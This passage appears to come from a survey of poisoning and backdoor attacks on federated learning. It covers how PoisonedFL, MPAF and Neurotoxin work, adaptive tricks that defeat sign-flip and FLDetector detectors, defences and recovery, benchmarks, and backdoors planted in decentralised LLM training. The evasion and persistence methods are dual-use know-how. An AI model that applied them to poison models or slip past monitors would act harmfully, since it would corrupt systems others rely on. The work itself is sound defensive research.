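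The CRFL guarantee depends on how many participants are malicious, how much of their data they poison, how large the trigger is and how much they scale up their updates, so the maximum number of malicious participants it tolerates is higher if each does less. The proof assumes convex losses, which rules out most deep networks. Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger backdoors but makes the model less accurate.

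## Repeated rounds: how malicious influence builds up or fades

A robust aggregation rule limits how far malicious participants can move the model in one round, but each round starts from the model the last one produced. Small shifts therefore add up if malicious participants keep pushing in the same direction. Honest participants keep training the model to fit their own data, which tends to undo earlier shifts.

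Suppose honest training removes a share r of a parameter's deviation from its best value in each round, and the adversary adds b. The deviation then grows towards b/r. With r = 10% and b = 0.01, it approaches 0.1, ten times a single push. If the adversary leaves, the deviation falls below half its value within seven rounds. With r = 1% and the same b, it approaches 1.0 and takes 69 rounds to halve. An adversary therefore gains most by pushing steadily on parameters that honest training rarely corrects.

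### Attacks that cancel themselves out

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that earlier untargeted attacks lose much of their effect because the malicious updates change direction between rounds. They trained a digit recogniser on MNIST, using the trimmed mean to combine updates, and added one fake participant for every five genuine ones. In each round, they measured the flipping rate, the share of parameters that the malicious updates pushed in the opposite direction from the round before.

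Under the Fang attack, the flipping rate was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model made many errors. The rate then rose above 40% for roughly the last 1,500 rounds, and the model recovered. If a push of size 1 has a 40% chance of reversing each round, 1,000 pushes typically move a parameter by only about 39, even without any correction from honest training.

The flipping rate of MPAF was above 35% throughout. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, designed this attack for fake participants that have no data. The adversary picks a base model w′ with low accuracy, such as one with random parameters, and each fake participant sends

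g_i = λ(w′ − w)

where λ is a large factor. Cao and Gong suspected that two simpler attacks had failed because their effects cancelled out between rounds, so they gave MPAF a fixed target. But a fixed target doesn't guarantee a fixed direction. If a parameter is 0.5 in the base model and 0.4 in the global model, the fakes push it up. If it overshoots to 0.6, they push it down again.

MPAF still does considerable damage. With 1,000 genuine participants and 100 fake ones, it lowered accuracy by 32% under the trimmed mean on Purchase, a dataset for sorting shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, while the simpler attacks lowered it by at most 4%. Adding a norm limit to the trimmed mean didn't stop MPAF either. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy with any limit was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack.

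### A fixed direction with adjustable strength

Xie, Fang and Gong's attack, PoisonedFL, pushes the model in the same direction every round. Before the attack starts, the adversary randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and all the fake participants keep to this choice until training ends. A model that moves far enough in a random direction does no better than guessing.

The adversary keeps the direction of its fake updates fixed and changes only their size. It uses the latest change in the global model to estimate how large honest updates are for each parameter, and gives its own updates similar proportions. It also checks whether the global model has recently moved in the chosen direction. About half of the parameters would have moved that way by chance even if the server had filtered out every fake update, so if the match isn't clearly better than that, the adversary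 sends smaller updates. It doesn't need training data or knowledge of the aggregation rule, but it must receive the global model regularly.

The table shows the share of test examples that the final model got wrong. There were 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones, and a tenth of all participants took part in each round. Guessing would give an error of 90% on MNIST and 99% on Purchase.

| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, MPAF | MNIST, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, MPAF | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
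|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (federated averaging) | 2.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 8.7% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.8% | 75.3% | 11.1% | 12.1% | 73.6% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 70.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 8.4% | 35.1% | 53.9% |
| Norm limit | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% | 8.3% | 26.0% | 70.7% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 88.7% | 21.5% | 23.5% | 67.3% |
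| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.7% | 88.6% | 12.3% | 12.0% | 28.1% |
| FLCert | 3.3% | 6.5% | 88.1% | 18.3% | 34.9% | 43.6% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% | 4.7% | 90.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 99.4% |

The other three datasets were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Across all five datasets, PoisonedFL raised the error by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and rule, the final model was about as accurate as random guessing, or worse. The combination most resistant to the attack was FLAME on Purchase.

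The defences weakened the attack in each round, but its remaining effect accumulated across rounds. For example, a norm limit shortens a fake update without changing its direction. PoisonedFL also worked on IID data, where honest updates vary little, which limits attacks that hide within that variation. On CIFAR-10, fake participants numbering 5% of the genuine ones defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The next section considers whether an adversary could register enough fake participants in a real federation.

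A server can also look for updates that keep a constant direction. Xie and colleagues tested a detector that counts how many signs in each participant's update flip from one round to the next, averages the count over recent rounds and divides the participants into two clusters. If the clusters are far enough apart, the server removes the participants in the cluster with fewer flips and retrains. The detector identified the original attack accurately on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues then had each fake participant flip the signs of a few randomly chosen parameters in every round and give those parameters tiny values. Detection accuracy fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the model.

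The adapted attack targets this particular detector. FoolsGold, which wasn't among the eight defences, compares updates summed over many rounds. Random reversals should largely cancel in those sums, so FoolsGold might still recognise the fakes if the same identities kept returning. A second detector looked for updates that were too similar to one another, but adding random noise to the sizes of the fakes defeated it. Scaling down the model's total change at the end of training reduced the error somewhat, but the model had still moved in the wrong direction.

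### How long backdoors last

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives until the model is deployed. Honest participants rarely train against the trigger, but their updates keep changing the parameter values that the backdoor depends on.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from the attacker's departure until the backdoor's success rate drops below 50%. The paper's attack, also called Neurotoxin, exploits the fact that a few parameters account for most of the length of a typical honest update. The attacker finds the parameters that moved most in the global model's latest change and trains the backdoor without altering them. In the calculation above, this means choosing parameters with a small r.

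The table gives lifespans for a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. The server limited the norm of every update, and the attacker controlled one participant in each round it attacked.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 participants per round, 40 attacked rounds | 17 rounds | 70 rounds |
| The same, with noise added by the server | 13 rounds | 41 rounds |
| 10 per round, 80 attacked rounds, three-word trigger | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
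| The same, two-word trigger | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| The same, one-word trigger | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |
| 100 per round, 150 attacked rounds | 56 rounds | 154 rounds |

The ordinary backdoor faded fastest when the trigger was a single common word, because honest participants constantly train on common words, and Neurotoxin made the most difference in that case. Noise shortened the lifespan of the Neurotoxin backdoor by 41% and that of the ordinary backdoor by 24%, probably because noise disturbs all parameters equally, including those that honest updates leave unchanged. A defence that applies only the largest parameter changes in each round, which discards most of what Neurotoxin sends, weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

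Even the longest of these lifespans, 154 rounds, would cover only about two days of the Gboard run described earlier, which averaged about 79 rounds a day. The comparison is rough because Gboard's rounds were far larger, but it suggests that an attacker who leaves halfway through a month of training would probably lose the backdoor before release.

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, make a backdoor last by anticipating what other participants will do. The estimates described under model broadcast concern the others' contributions to the current round. Here, the attacker also simulates several later rounds, using its own clean data to stand in for theirs. It then searches for the update that minimises

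Σ [L_backdoor(w_j) + L_clean(w_j)]

where w_j is the simulated global model after j rounds and the sum runs over the simulated rounds. An update that works immediately but disappears in the next round gets a poor score.

The attack improves most on an ordinary backdoor when the server selects the attacker irregularly. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, and training continued to round 2,000. After the last attack, the average success rate was 73.8%, compared with 47.6% for an ordinary backdoor. When the attacker took part in consecutive rounds, the rates were closer, at 68.0% and 63.7%. With random rounds, the rates for next-word prediction were 31.3% and 11.0%, while those for tweet classification were close, at 29.9% and 26.9%.

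Neurotoxin planted its backdoor more slowly under random selection, where the attacker seldom had the previous round's change and had to estimate it from its own data. Wen and colleagues built their attack for servers that rely on a norm limit, and found that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median mitigate the attack.

### Early and late attacks, one round and many

Honest training repairs earlier damage, so attacks late in training usually matter more. In tests by Tolpegin and colleagues, for example, label flipping that stopped after round 75 of 200 had almost no lasting effect.

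Mapakshi and colleagues compared attack timings on MNIST with 25% malicious participants, who attacked in all ten rounds, in the middle 30% or in the last 30%. Label flipping in the middle had little effect on most of the eight kinds of model they tested, while flipping at the end or throughout did more harm. A version of MPAF lowered the accuracy of three kinds of neural network to the level of guessing. An outlier detector restored more of that accuracy after an attack in the middle than after one at the end. However, ten rounds is a very short run and leaves only three or four honest rounds after the middle attack.

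Timing is also one reason Cao and Gong dispute Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that plain averaging is robust when few devices are compromised. They accept that a rare malicious participant's influence usually fades, but argue that security depends on the worst case, and the server might select that participant near the end of training. In the earlier example, with 0.01% malicious participants and 1,000 places per round, the chance that the server selects at least one malicious participant in the last ten rounds is about 63%. However, one update among 1,000 can do serious damage only if the server doesn't limit its size.

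Model replacement can install a backdoor in a single round for the same reason. With a norm limit, the attacker needs many rounds. In the Neurotoxin experiments, the ordinary backdoor needed at least 40 attacked rounds to reach a 100% success rate for every trigger, even with one malicious participant among ten. No single phone would be selected that often in a cross-device federation, so the adversary needs a large pool of devices or identities. A malicious hospital that takes part in every round does not need such a pool.

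The server's operator can restrict the final rounds of training to trusted participants. This should repair untargeted damage done late in training, but it removes a backdoor only if the trusted rounds continue for longer than the backdoor would last, and the operator doesn't know how long that is.

### Behaving well between attacks

If the server keeps reputations, a malicious participant can train honestly for a while to avoid being excluded. One scheme by Wan and colleagues also considers the last ten rounds. If the server catches a participant in two of them, this short record, including the starting counts, still gives the participant an average selection probability of 9/12, or 75%. The damage comes from malicious updates the server fails to detect, since it discards the rest.

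*Fast, Private, and Protected* evaluates whole rounds instead of individual updates, so it works with secure aggregation. If the average loss that participants report rises by more than 25%, the server rejects the round, restores the last approved model, and multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part by 0.85. After an approved round, it multiplies reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. One approved round cancels one rejected round (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02), so a participant that alternates between them returns to full reputation each time. Honest participants in a rejected round also lose reputation and recover it the same way.

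The 25% threshold also allows gradual damage. An attack that raised the loss by 20% in each round would pass every check, because each approved model becomes the standard for the next. After five rounds, the loss would be about 2.5 times as high. In the published test, one of the 12 participants sent random noise and made no attempt to stay below the threshold. The method still reached nearly 80% accuracy, while plain averaging failed completely.

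*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) describes a more direct check for changes in behaviour. The server compares each participant's model with the previous global model and with models from that participant that it verified in earlier rounds. This should expose a sudden change after a long honest period, but it might miss a slow change if each new model stays close to the last verified one. The server also needs access to individual models, and participants must return often enough to build up a history.

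### Checking updates against a prediction

*FLDetector* (2022) addresses federations with many malicious participants, which robust rules often can't handle. It relies on the fact that an honest participant's updates all come from the same data. The server can therefore predict how the next update should differ from the last one:

predicted gradient = previous gradient + H · (change in the global model)

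H estimates how the gradient varies with the parameters. Suppose a participant's gradient for one parameter was −2.0, and it rises by 0.2 for each increase of 0.1 in the parameter. If the parameter's global value has since risen from 2.0 to 2.2, the server predicts a gradient of −1.6. A submitted gradient of +2.0 would be far from this prediction. Random batches cause some error in honest updates too, so the server flags only participants whose errors stay large over several rounds.

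FLDetector catches attackers whose updates change erratically, but PoisonedFL's updates are consistent by design. PoisonedFL drove the error to 90% or more on all five datasets when FLDetector was in use. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports that FLDetector missed malicious participants in many other cases, and attributes this to non-IID data. *FedUP* (2025) states that existing detection methods stop working when malicious participants are the majority.

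None of the eight defences tested against PoisonedFL used worker momentum, the running average from the aggregation step that makes a steady attack harder to conceal.

A server can also investigate after an attack has succeeded. *Tracing Back* proposes FLForensics, which starts from an input that the finished model misclassifies and identifies the participants who caused the error. Its accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in every experiment. On CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest participants, while a version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of them. Tracing cannot prevent the first harm, and it requires the server to have stored information from training.

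### Rollback and recovery

After identifying the malicious participants, the server still has a poisoned model. It could return to an earlier version, but *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server may not know when the attack began. The safe option is to exclude the malicious participants and train again from the beginning, which requires everyone else to repeat all their training.

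FedRecover also restarts training, but the server estimates most of the updates itself. During the original training, the server stores every global model and every participant's update. In each recovery round, it corrects a participant's old gradient for the difference between the old and the recovered model. The correction uses the same kind of formula as FLDetector, but with a separate H for each participant. In the example above, the gradient was −2.0 at a parameter value of 2.0. If the recovered model has a value of 2.5 in that round, the estimate is −1.0.

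Small errors in these estimates build up, so the server periodically requests real updates from participants. In the main experiments, it did so in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. It also did so whenever an estimate looked abnormally large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, there are about 222 scheduled requests, which saves each participant roughly 89% of the work.

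The recovered models were about as accurate as fully retrained ones. In one test on MNIST, 40 of 100 participants were malicious and their backdoor attack succeeded every time. Both FedRecover and full retraining reduced the attack success rate to 1%, with an error of 7% on ordinary images. Reusing the old updates without corrections produced models little more accurate than guessing.

Recovery's results also stayed close to full retraining when the detector made mistakes, except under plain averaging when it missed 40% or more of the malicious participants. Cao and colleagues also tested fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 examples to do as well as recovery, and it did much worse when those examples differed from the participants' data.

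Participants do less work, but the server must store every individual update. With 100 participants, 2,000 rounds and a network of 199,210 parameters, the updates alone would take up about 159 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A large model would need thousands of times as much. The server must also be able to see each update, which secure aggregation prevents, and the participants must still be available when the server requests new ones. A consortium of hospitals could meet these conditions more easily than a federation of phones that take part once or twice.

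## Measured damage under realistic conditions

Many of the experiments described so far gave the adversary control of 10% to 50% of participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of its users would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues used this figure in 2021 to argue that research on poisoning had exaggerated the danger to deployed systems. Others replied that fake participants cost far less than hacked phones, and the question is still open.

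### How many phones an adversary could control

An adversary must control a phone's software to poison its updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider three ways to gain that control on many phones: buying phones for about $25 each and disabling their protections, renting access to a network of hacked devices, or hijacking a popular app or a component that many apps share. The adversary would also have to evade malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices, and would need engineers to update the malicious code whenever the app or its training tasks changed. Someone with that much access could instead steal passwords, commit bank fraud or demand ransoms.

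"Back to the Drawing Board" concludes that an adversary could realistically control up to 0.01% of participants for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they were close to production federated learning systems, but their employer had a stake in the answer.

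The table shows the effect of these shares under plain averaging. FEMNIST contains characters from 3,400 writers, and the experiment divided each writer's data among ten participants.

| Dataset | Participants | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
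| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because they come from the paper's introduction and differ from those in its results section, which gives a loss of about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is also hard to interpret, because 0.01% of 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant.

A larger problem is that these accuracies are the highest the model reached in any round, not those of the final model. In the model poisoning attack, the participant trained the model to make more errors and then multiplied its update by a factor as large as 10^20. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, one such upload prevents all further learning. The FEMNIST run selected 50 participants in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 selections in total. If 0.01% of participants are malicious, the chance that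 none of them is ever selected is 0.9999^25,000, or about 8%. In most runs, the reported accuracy is therefore probably that of a model from before the first malicious upload. An operator could recover that model only by keeping old versions and noticing the failure.

The result also depends on rounds being small. With the same share of malicious participants, a round of 6,500 phones, like those in the Gboard run described earlier, has about a 48% chance of including at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds make model poisoning more effective under plain averaging, though not under the other rules they tested. Their data are much stronger evidence that plain averaging tolerates a few data poisoners than that it tolerates model poisoners.

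### What simple limits achieve

The case for robustness is much stronger when the server limits the norm of each update. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared norm bounding with the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, using attacks tailored to each rule. To attack norm bounding, the attacker trained the model to make more errors and scaled the update to the maximum permitted norm. When up to 1% of participants were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings under all three rules.

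They also tested whether small effects would accumulate over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants poisoning their updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean showed no loss, and norm bounding lost less than five points. When 10% of participants poisoned their updates, norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST. It also needs far less computation than Multi-Krum.

Limiting the size of local datasets helps against data poisoning. In the experiments with plain averaging, each malicious participant trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest participant had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. More mislabelled examples produce a longer update. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average the most a phone could process in a round. Within that limit, data poisoning had a negligible effect under the robust rules, and under plain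 averaging the effect depended on the dataset. The training software can enforce the limit against an adversary who controls only the data, but an adversary who controls the software can ignore it.

The cross-silo experiments covered only data poisoning. They simulated 50 organisations that each collect records from many users, some of whom submit large amounts of poisoned data. The attack had no effect even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. Honest users outnumbered malicious ones inside each organisation in the first case, and honest organisations outnumbered those with malicious users in the second.

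This experiment covers a hospital with a few dishonest patients, but not a dishonest hospital like the one that damaged the model in Tertulino and colleagues' experiment. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test model poisoning by an organisation because they considered it too unlikely. An outsider would need lasting control of a bank's or hospital's systems, which is harder than a brief break-in to steal data, and an insider would risk prosecution.

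### Whether fake participants change the estimate

The estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% assume that the federation already keeps out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider facing millions of fakes should fix its admission checks before deploying federated learning. Cao and Gong, and later Xie, Fang and Gong, instead designed their attacks assuming that fake participants are easy to add.

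The disagreement matters because, under a norm limit of δ, a malicious share p can move the model by about pδ per round. If the malicious participants push in the same direction for 3,000 rounds, without any correction from honest training, that adds up to:

- 0.3δ if 0.01% are malicious, less than one update of the maximum length.
- 3δ if 0.1% are malicious.
- 500δ if one participant in six is malicious, as in the main PoisonedFL experiments.

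Norm bounding can therefore be adequate in the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues and fail against PoisonedFL.

The realistic share of malicious participants depends on how participants are admitted. Without attestation, an attacker could reach one in six mostly by registering enough accounts. With attestation, each participant requires a real phone. About 35.5 million phones were available for the Gboard run, so adding fakes equal to 5% of that number would take about 1.8 million phones, which would cost about $44 million at $25 each. Reaching 0.01% would take about 3,550 phones and cost about $89,000.

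The cost alone would therefore not stop a determined adversary from reaching 0.01%, and phones that are always charging would be selected disproportionately often. But the adversary could use such phones only to poison data, and would also have to defeat the attestation to send the invented updates that PoisonedFL needs. The low estimates are plausible for a system like Gboard, but not for an app that accepts anyone who registers.

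### The FLPoison benchmark

The studies so far each tested a few attacks and defences under their own conditions. But the earlier comparison of crafted updates, under the upload step, came from Zhang and colleagues' common benchmark, FLPoison. It covers 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms, and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. Every participant took part in every round. Four of 20 participants were malicious in runs with several local epochs, and apparently 24 of 50 in runs with a single local step. These conditions are closer to those of a consortium with compromised members than to those of a federation of phones.

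The table shows averages over all the attacks of each type. Higher is better for accuracy and lower is better for attack success.

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Attack success of data poisoning, MNIST | Attack success of data poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm limit | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
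| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

No defence was best in every column. FLTrust preserved accuracy best, but on CIFAR-10 it let almost half of the targeted attacks succeed. It was also given clean data from the same distribution as the participants' data, which a real server may lack. Krum blocked most backdoors on CIFAR-10 but was less accurate than plain averaging under model poisoning on MNIST. Its guarantee doesn't hold when 24 of 50 participants are malicious, so its poor result is partly due to a setting it wasn't designed for.

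In the benchmark, norm bounding improved accuracy under model poisoning but barely reduced attack success. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which leaves an important gap in the case for simple defences. However, the benchmark doesn't show that norm bounding would fail against backdoors when 0.01% or 0.1% of participants are malicious, because it used far higher shares.

BadNets, the ordinary trigger backdoor described under local training, was the most effective backdoor and one of the simplest. Its attack success rate, averaged over all the defences that ran, was 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. Model replacement reached 58.4% and 57.3%, the distributed backdoor attack 39.6% and 63.3%, and backdoors that use rare natural inputs 59.7% and 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of the simple attacks to their having few settings, so that they need little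 adjustment for each dataset.

Non-IID data weakened most defences. With one local step per round on MNIST, DnC's average accuracy under model poisoning was 95.1% with IID data and 66.1% with non-IID data. FLTrust's fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Averaged over both datasets and both algorithms, accuracy with non-IID data stayed near 80% only with FLTrust. The next best defences, DnC and the norm limit, kept it at about 66%. Like most experiments, the benchmark made data non-IID only by varying how often each label occurred.

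In a smaller test on MNIST, they also raised the malicious share from 10% to 48%, and accuracy fell by a further 15% under random updates and 35% under sign-flipping. The benchmark's results at high malicious shares therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for a federation where one participant in a thousand is malicious.

### How experiments make defences look better

High malicious shares make attacks look more dangerous than they would be in many deployments, but other common choices make defences look better than they are. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers that proposed defences and found six problems:

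- About 30% tested only on MNIST, which is so easy to learn that a model can stay accurate even under a weak defence.
- About half used IID data, which makes malicious updates easier to find.
- About 40% used an algorithm with one local step per round. It learns more slowly than federated averaging and gives the adversary more rounds to act.
- Only 24% tested a cross-device federation.
- About 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels.
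- Only 4% measured accuracy for individual participants instead of reporting a single overall figure.

The third problem can make a defence look worse as well as better, because a slow algorithm also prolongs the attack. All six problems make it hard to know whether a result comes from the defence or from the test.

Khan and colleagues then repeated tests of three defences under harder conditions, usually with 20% malicious participants. Under the trimmed mean, the Fang attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST with federated averaging, but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was 80% when the data was divided moderately unevenly among participants and 59% when it was divided very unevenly. With the very uneven division, a stronger attack that adapts its direction to the dataset reduced accuracy to 51%.

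FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update, found every malicious participant on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST. Honest updates on FEMNIST varied so much that malicious ones didn't stand out.

They also designed an attack for FLDetector. A malicious participant calculates the same prediction as the server and adds to it a harmful change about as large as the usual prediction error. The update looks normal because the server checks only its distance from the prediction. With federated averaging, FLDetector missed every malicious participant on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST when 5% to 20% of participants were malicious. With the slower algorithm, FLDetector also wrongly flagged up to 62% of honest participants.

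These errors affect recovery, which depends on identifying the malicious participants. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover tolerated an imperfect detector in most cases. But when Khan and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST with a detector that misclassified 30% of both honest and malicious participants, it reached only 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack. Even without these misclassifications, accuracy after recovery was 11 points below the original on FEMNIST and 19 points below it on CIFAR-10.

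FedRecover sometimes did worse than retraining from scratch. In one comparison, the server could request real updates in only 40 rounds. FedRecover used them to correct its estimates and reached about 76% accuracy, while 40 rounds of ordinary retraining reached about 80%. With a fast training algorithm, an operator may therefore do better to retrain, which also avoids FedRecover's large storage requirement.

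Overall accuracy also hid how unevenly the harm was spread across participants and classes. Under attack on FEMNIST, the global model was 66% accurate overall but less accurate than that for most participants. In another test, one class of CIFAR-10 had ten times as many training images as each of the others. The attack reduced overall accuracy from 68% to 48% and average accuracy per class from 52% to 27%. Overall accuracy fell less because the common class was less affected and made up much of the overall figure.

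Khan and colleagues also ran a larger test, which supports the view that plain averaging can be robust. They trained a next-word predictor on posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, over 1,500 rounds with 50 participants each. The Fang attack did considerable damage when 20% of users were malicious but none below a threshold that the paper gives as 5% in one place and 2% in another. At 2%, a round has one malicious participant on average.

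This result is much more favourable to plain averaging than the losses at 0.01% in the earlier study. Khan and colleagues emphasise the difference in datasets, but the attacks also differed, since the earlier study used updates of almost unlimited size. The two studies share two authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, so they are not fully independent support for the same view.

### Open training of language models

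Phones and hospitals contribute private data, but in a newer kind of federation, participants contribute computing power to train a language model on public text over the internet. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own part of the text and uploads an update, so the round has the same basic steps. Some runs have accepted only approved participants, including INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion).

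Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a run that anyone could join without approval or identification. Participants registered on the Bittensor blockchain and received tokens with real value for useful updates. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Since the payments attract people who want money without doing the work, the run used a scoring system called Gauntlet:

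1. A validator checks that updates arrive on time and in the right format. Participants also send a few of their model's parameters, so that the validator can see whether they are training from the current model. Each failed check reduces the participant's score by a quarter.
2. In each round, the validator selects five participants at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the model's loss on random text. It ranks the five and updates a long-term rating for each.
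3. It also measures the improvement on text that it assigned to that participant. An honest update should help more on the assigned text than on other text. A copied update shouldn't, because its original sender trained on something else.
4. The participant's score combines its rating with its record in step 3. The 15 participants with the highest scores get equal weight in the next change to the model, and the others get none.

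The aggregation then rescales every update to the same length, so no participant can dominate by sending a large one. It keeps only the sign of the combined value for each parameter and moves every parameter by the same amount. Rewards rise with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score, so running one strong participant is more profitable than running several weak ones. This discourages people from running Sybil identities for money, but not people who are willing to pay for influence.

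The validator can test updates this way because the training text is public, but the test can miss harmful updates. If 25 participants are active, the validator examines each about once every five rounds, so a participant with a good rating could send a harmful update in between. Lidin and colleagues list such isolated bad updates among the remaining risks, along with malicious behaviour that the scores don't detect. The scores could miss a backdoor, for example. If an update improves the model on ordinary text and also teaches it to respond to a rare phrase, the loss on random text is unlikely to reveal the phrase.

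The simulations of Gauntlet tested faults and differences between honest participants, not deliberate poisoning. One participant processed twice as much text as the baseline, and another fell three rounds behind. Gauntlet rated the first higher and the second lower.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run that used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta trained in its own data centres.

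The run had no identity check, but its hardware requirement was a barrier to entry. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so an adversary would have needed at least 72 to supply nine of about 17 updates in a round. All nine of its participants would also have had to score well enough to be selected. Each identity would have cost much more than a $25 phone, though the adversary would have needed far fewer identities for a majority.

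Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out updates that looked poor or dishonest, including suspected copies. The system also capped each round at 20 participants and deliberately kept some in reserve, so the difference between active and selected participants doesn't measure how many were malicious. The paper's evaluations don't include a poisoning test, and they measure the model's general ability, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

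*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies backdoors in smaller collaborative systems, where organisations train adapters for a language model and exchange them directly with their neighbours. One malicious organisation trained its adapter to refuse any prompt containing a secret trigger, and the behaviour spread to neighbours that had no poisoned examples. The average attack success rate among the neighbours was 48% to 63%. A defence called CHORUS, in which each organisation checks adapters before combining them, reduced this to at most 2.2%, which was within 0.6 percentage points of the result when the organisations knew who was malicious.

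In other studies of decentralised training, each participant holds only some of the model's layers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), a participant holding middle layers inserts a backdoor that makes the model answer unsafe prompts. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a way to detect participants who corrupt the signals passing between layers, and tests it with 25% of participants malicious at each stage. Participants in these studies affect one another within every training step, so the results don't apply directly to a horizontal round.

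### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents a deliberate poisoning attack on a deployed federation. The closest evidence comes from Lidin and colleagues, who remark that rescaling updates greatly reduced the impact of "byzantine peers" in practice. They don't say how many such peers there were or what those peers sent, and the term covers faulty participants as well as malicious ones. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which designs attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a few test deployments but no active system that pays its participants.

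The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that they don't happen, since operators can easily miss small losses of accuracy and unused backdoors. It also means that measurements of damage come from simulations, whose conditions differ widely.

| Study | Malicious share | Participation | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Mainly 0.01% to 1%, with tests up to 10% | 25 or 50 per round, from 1,000 to 34,000 | Non-IID images and shopping records | Simple limits are enough against untargeted attacks at realistic shares |
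| PoisonedFL experiments | Mainly one in six, all fake | A tenth per round, from 1,440 in the main tests | Images and shopping records | Small pushes in a constant direction can defeat most defences |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% and apparently 48% | All of 20 or 50 | IID and non-IID images | No defence is best against every attack, and most weaken on non-IID data |
| Khan and colleagues, repeated tests | 5% to 20% | All of 100 to 300 | Images of varying difficulty | Defences that work on MNIST can fail on harder data |
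| Khan and colleagues, Stack Overflow | Up to 20% | 50 per round, from 342,477 | Users' own posts | Plain averaging withstands the tested attack at low shares |
| Lidin and colleagues, 1.2-billion-parameter model | Unknown | The 15 highest-scoring participants | Public web text | Open training works, but its resistance to deliberate poisoning is untested |
| Lidin and colleagues, 72-billion-parameter model | Unknown | 16.9 per round on average | Mainly public web text | Open training works on a large scale, again without a poisoning test |
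| *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* | One organisation in the basic attack | Neighbours exchange adapters every round | Instructions for language models | One participant can spread a backdoor, and checks before aggregation nearly stop it |
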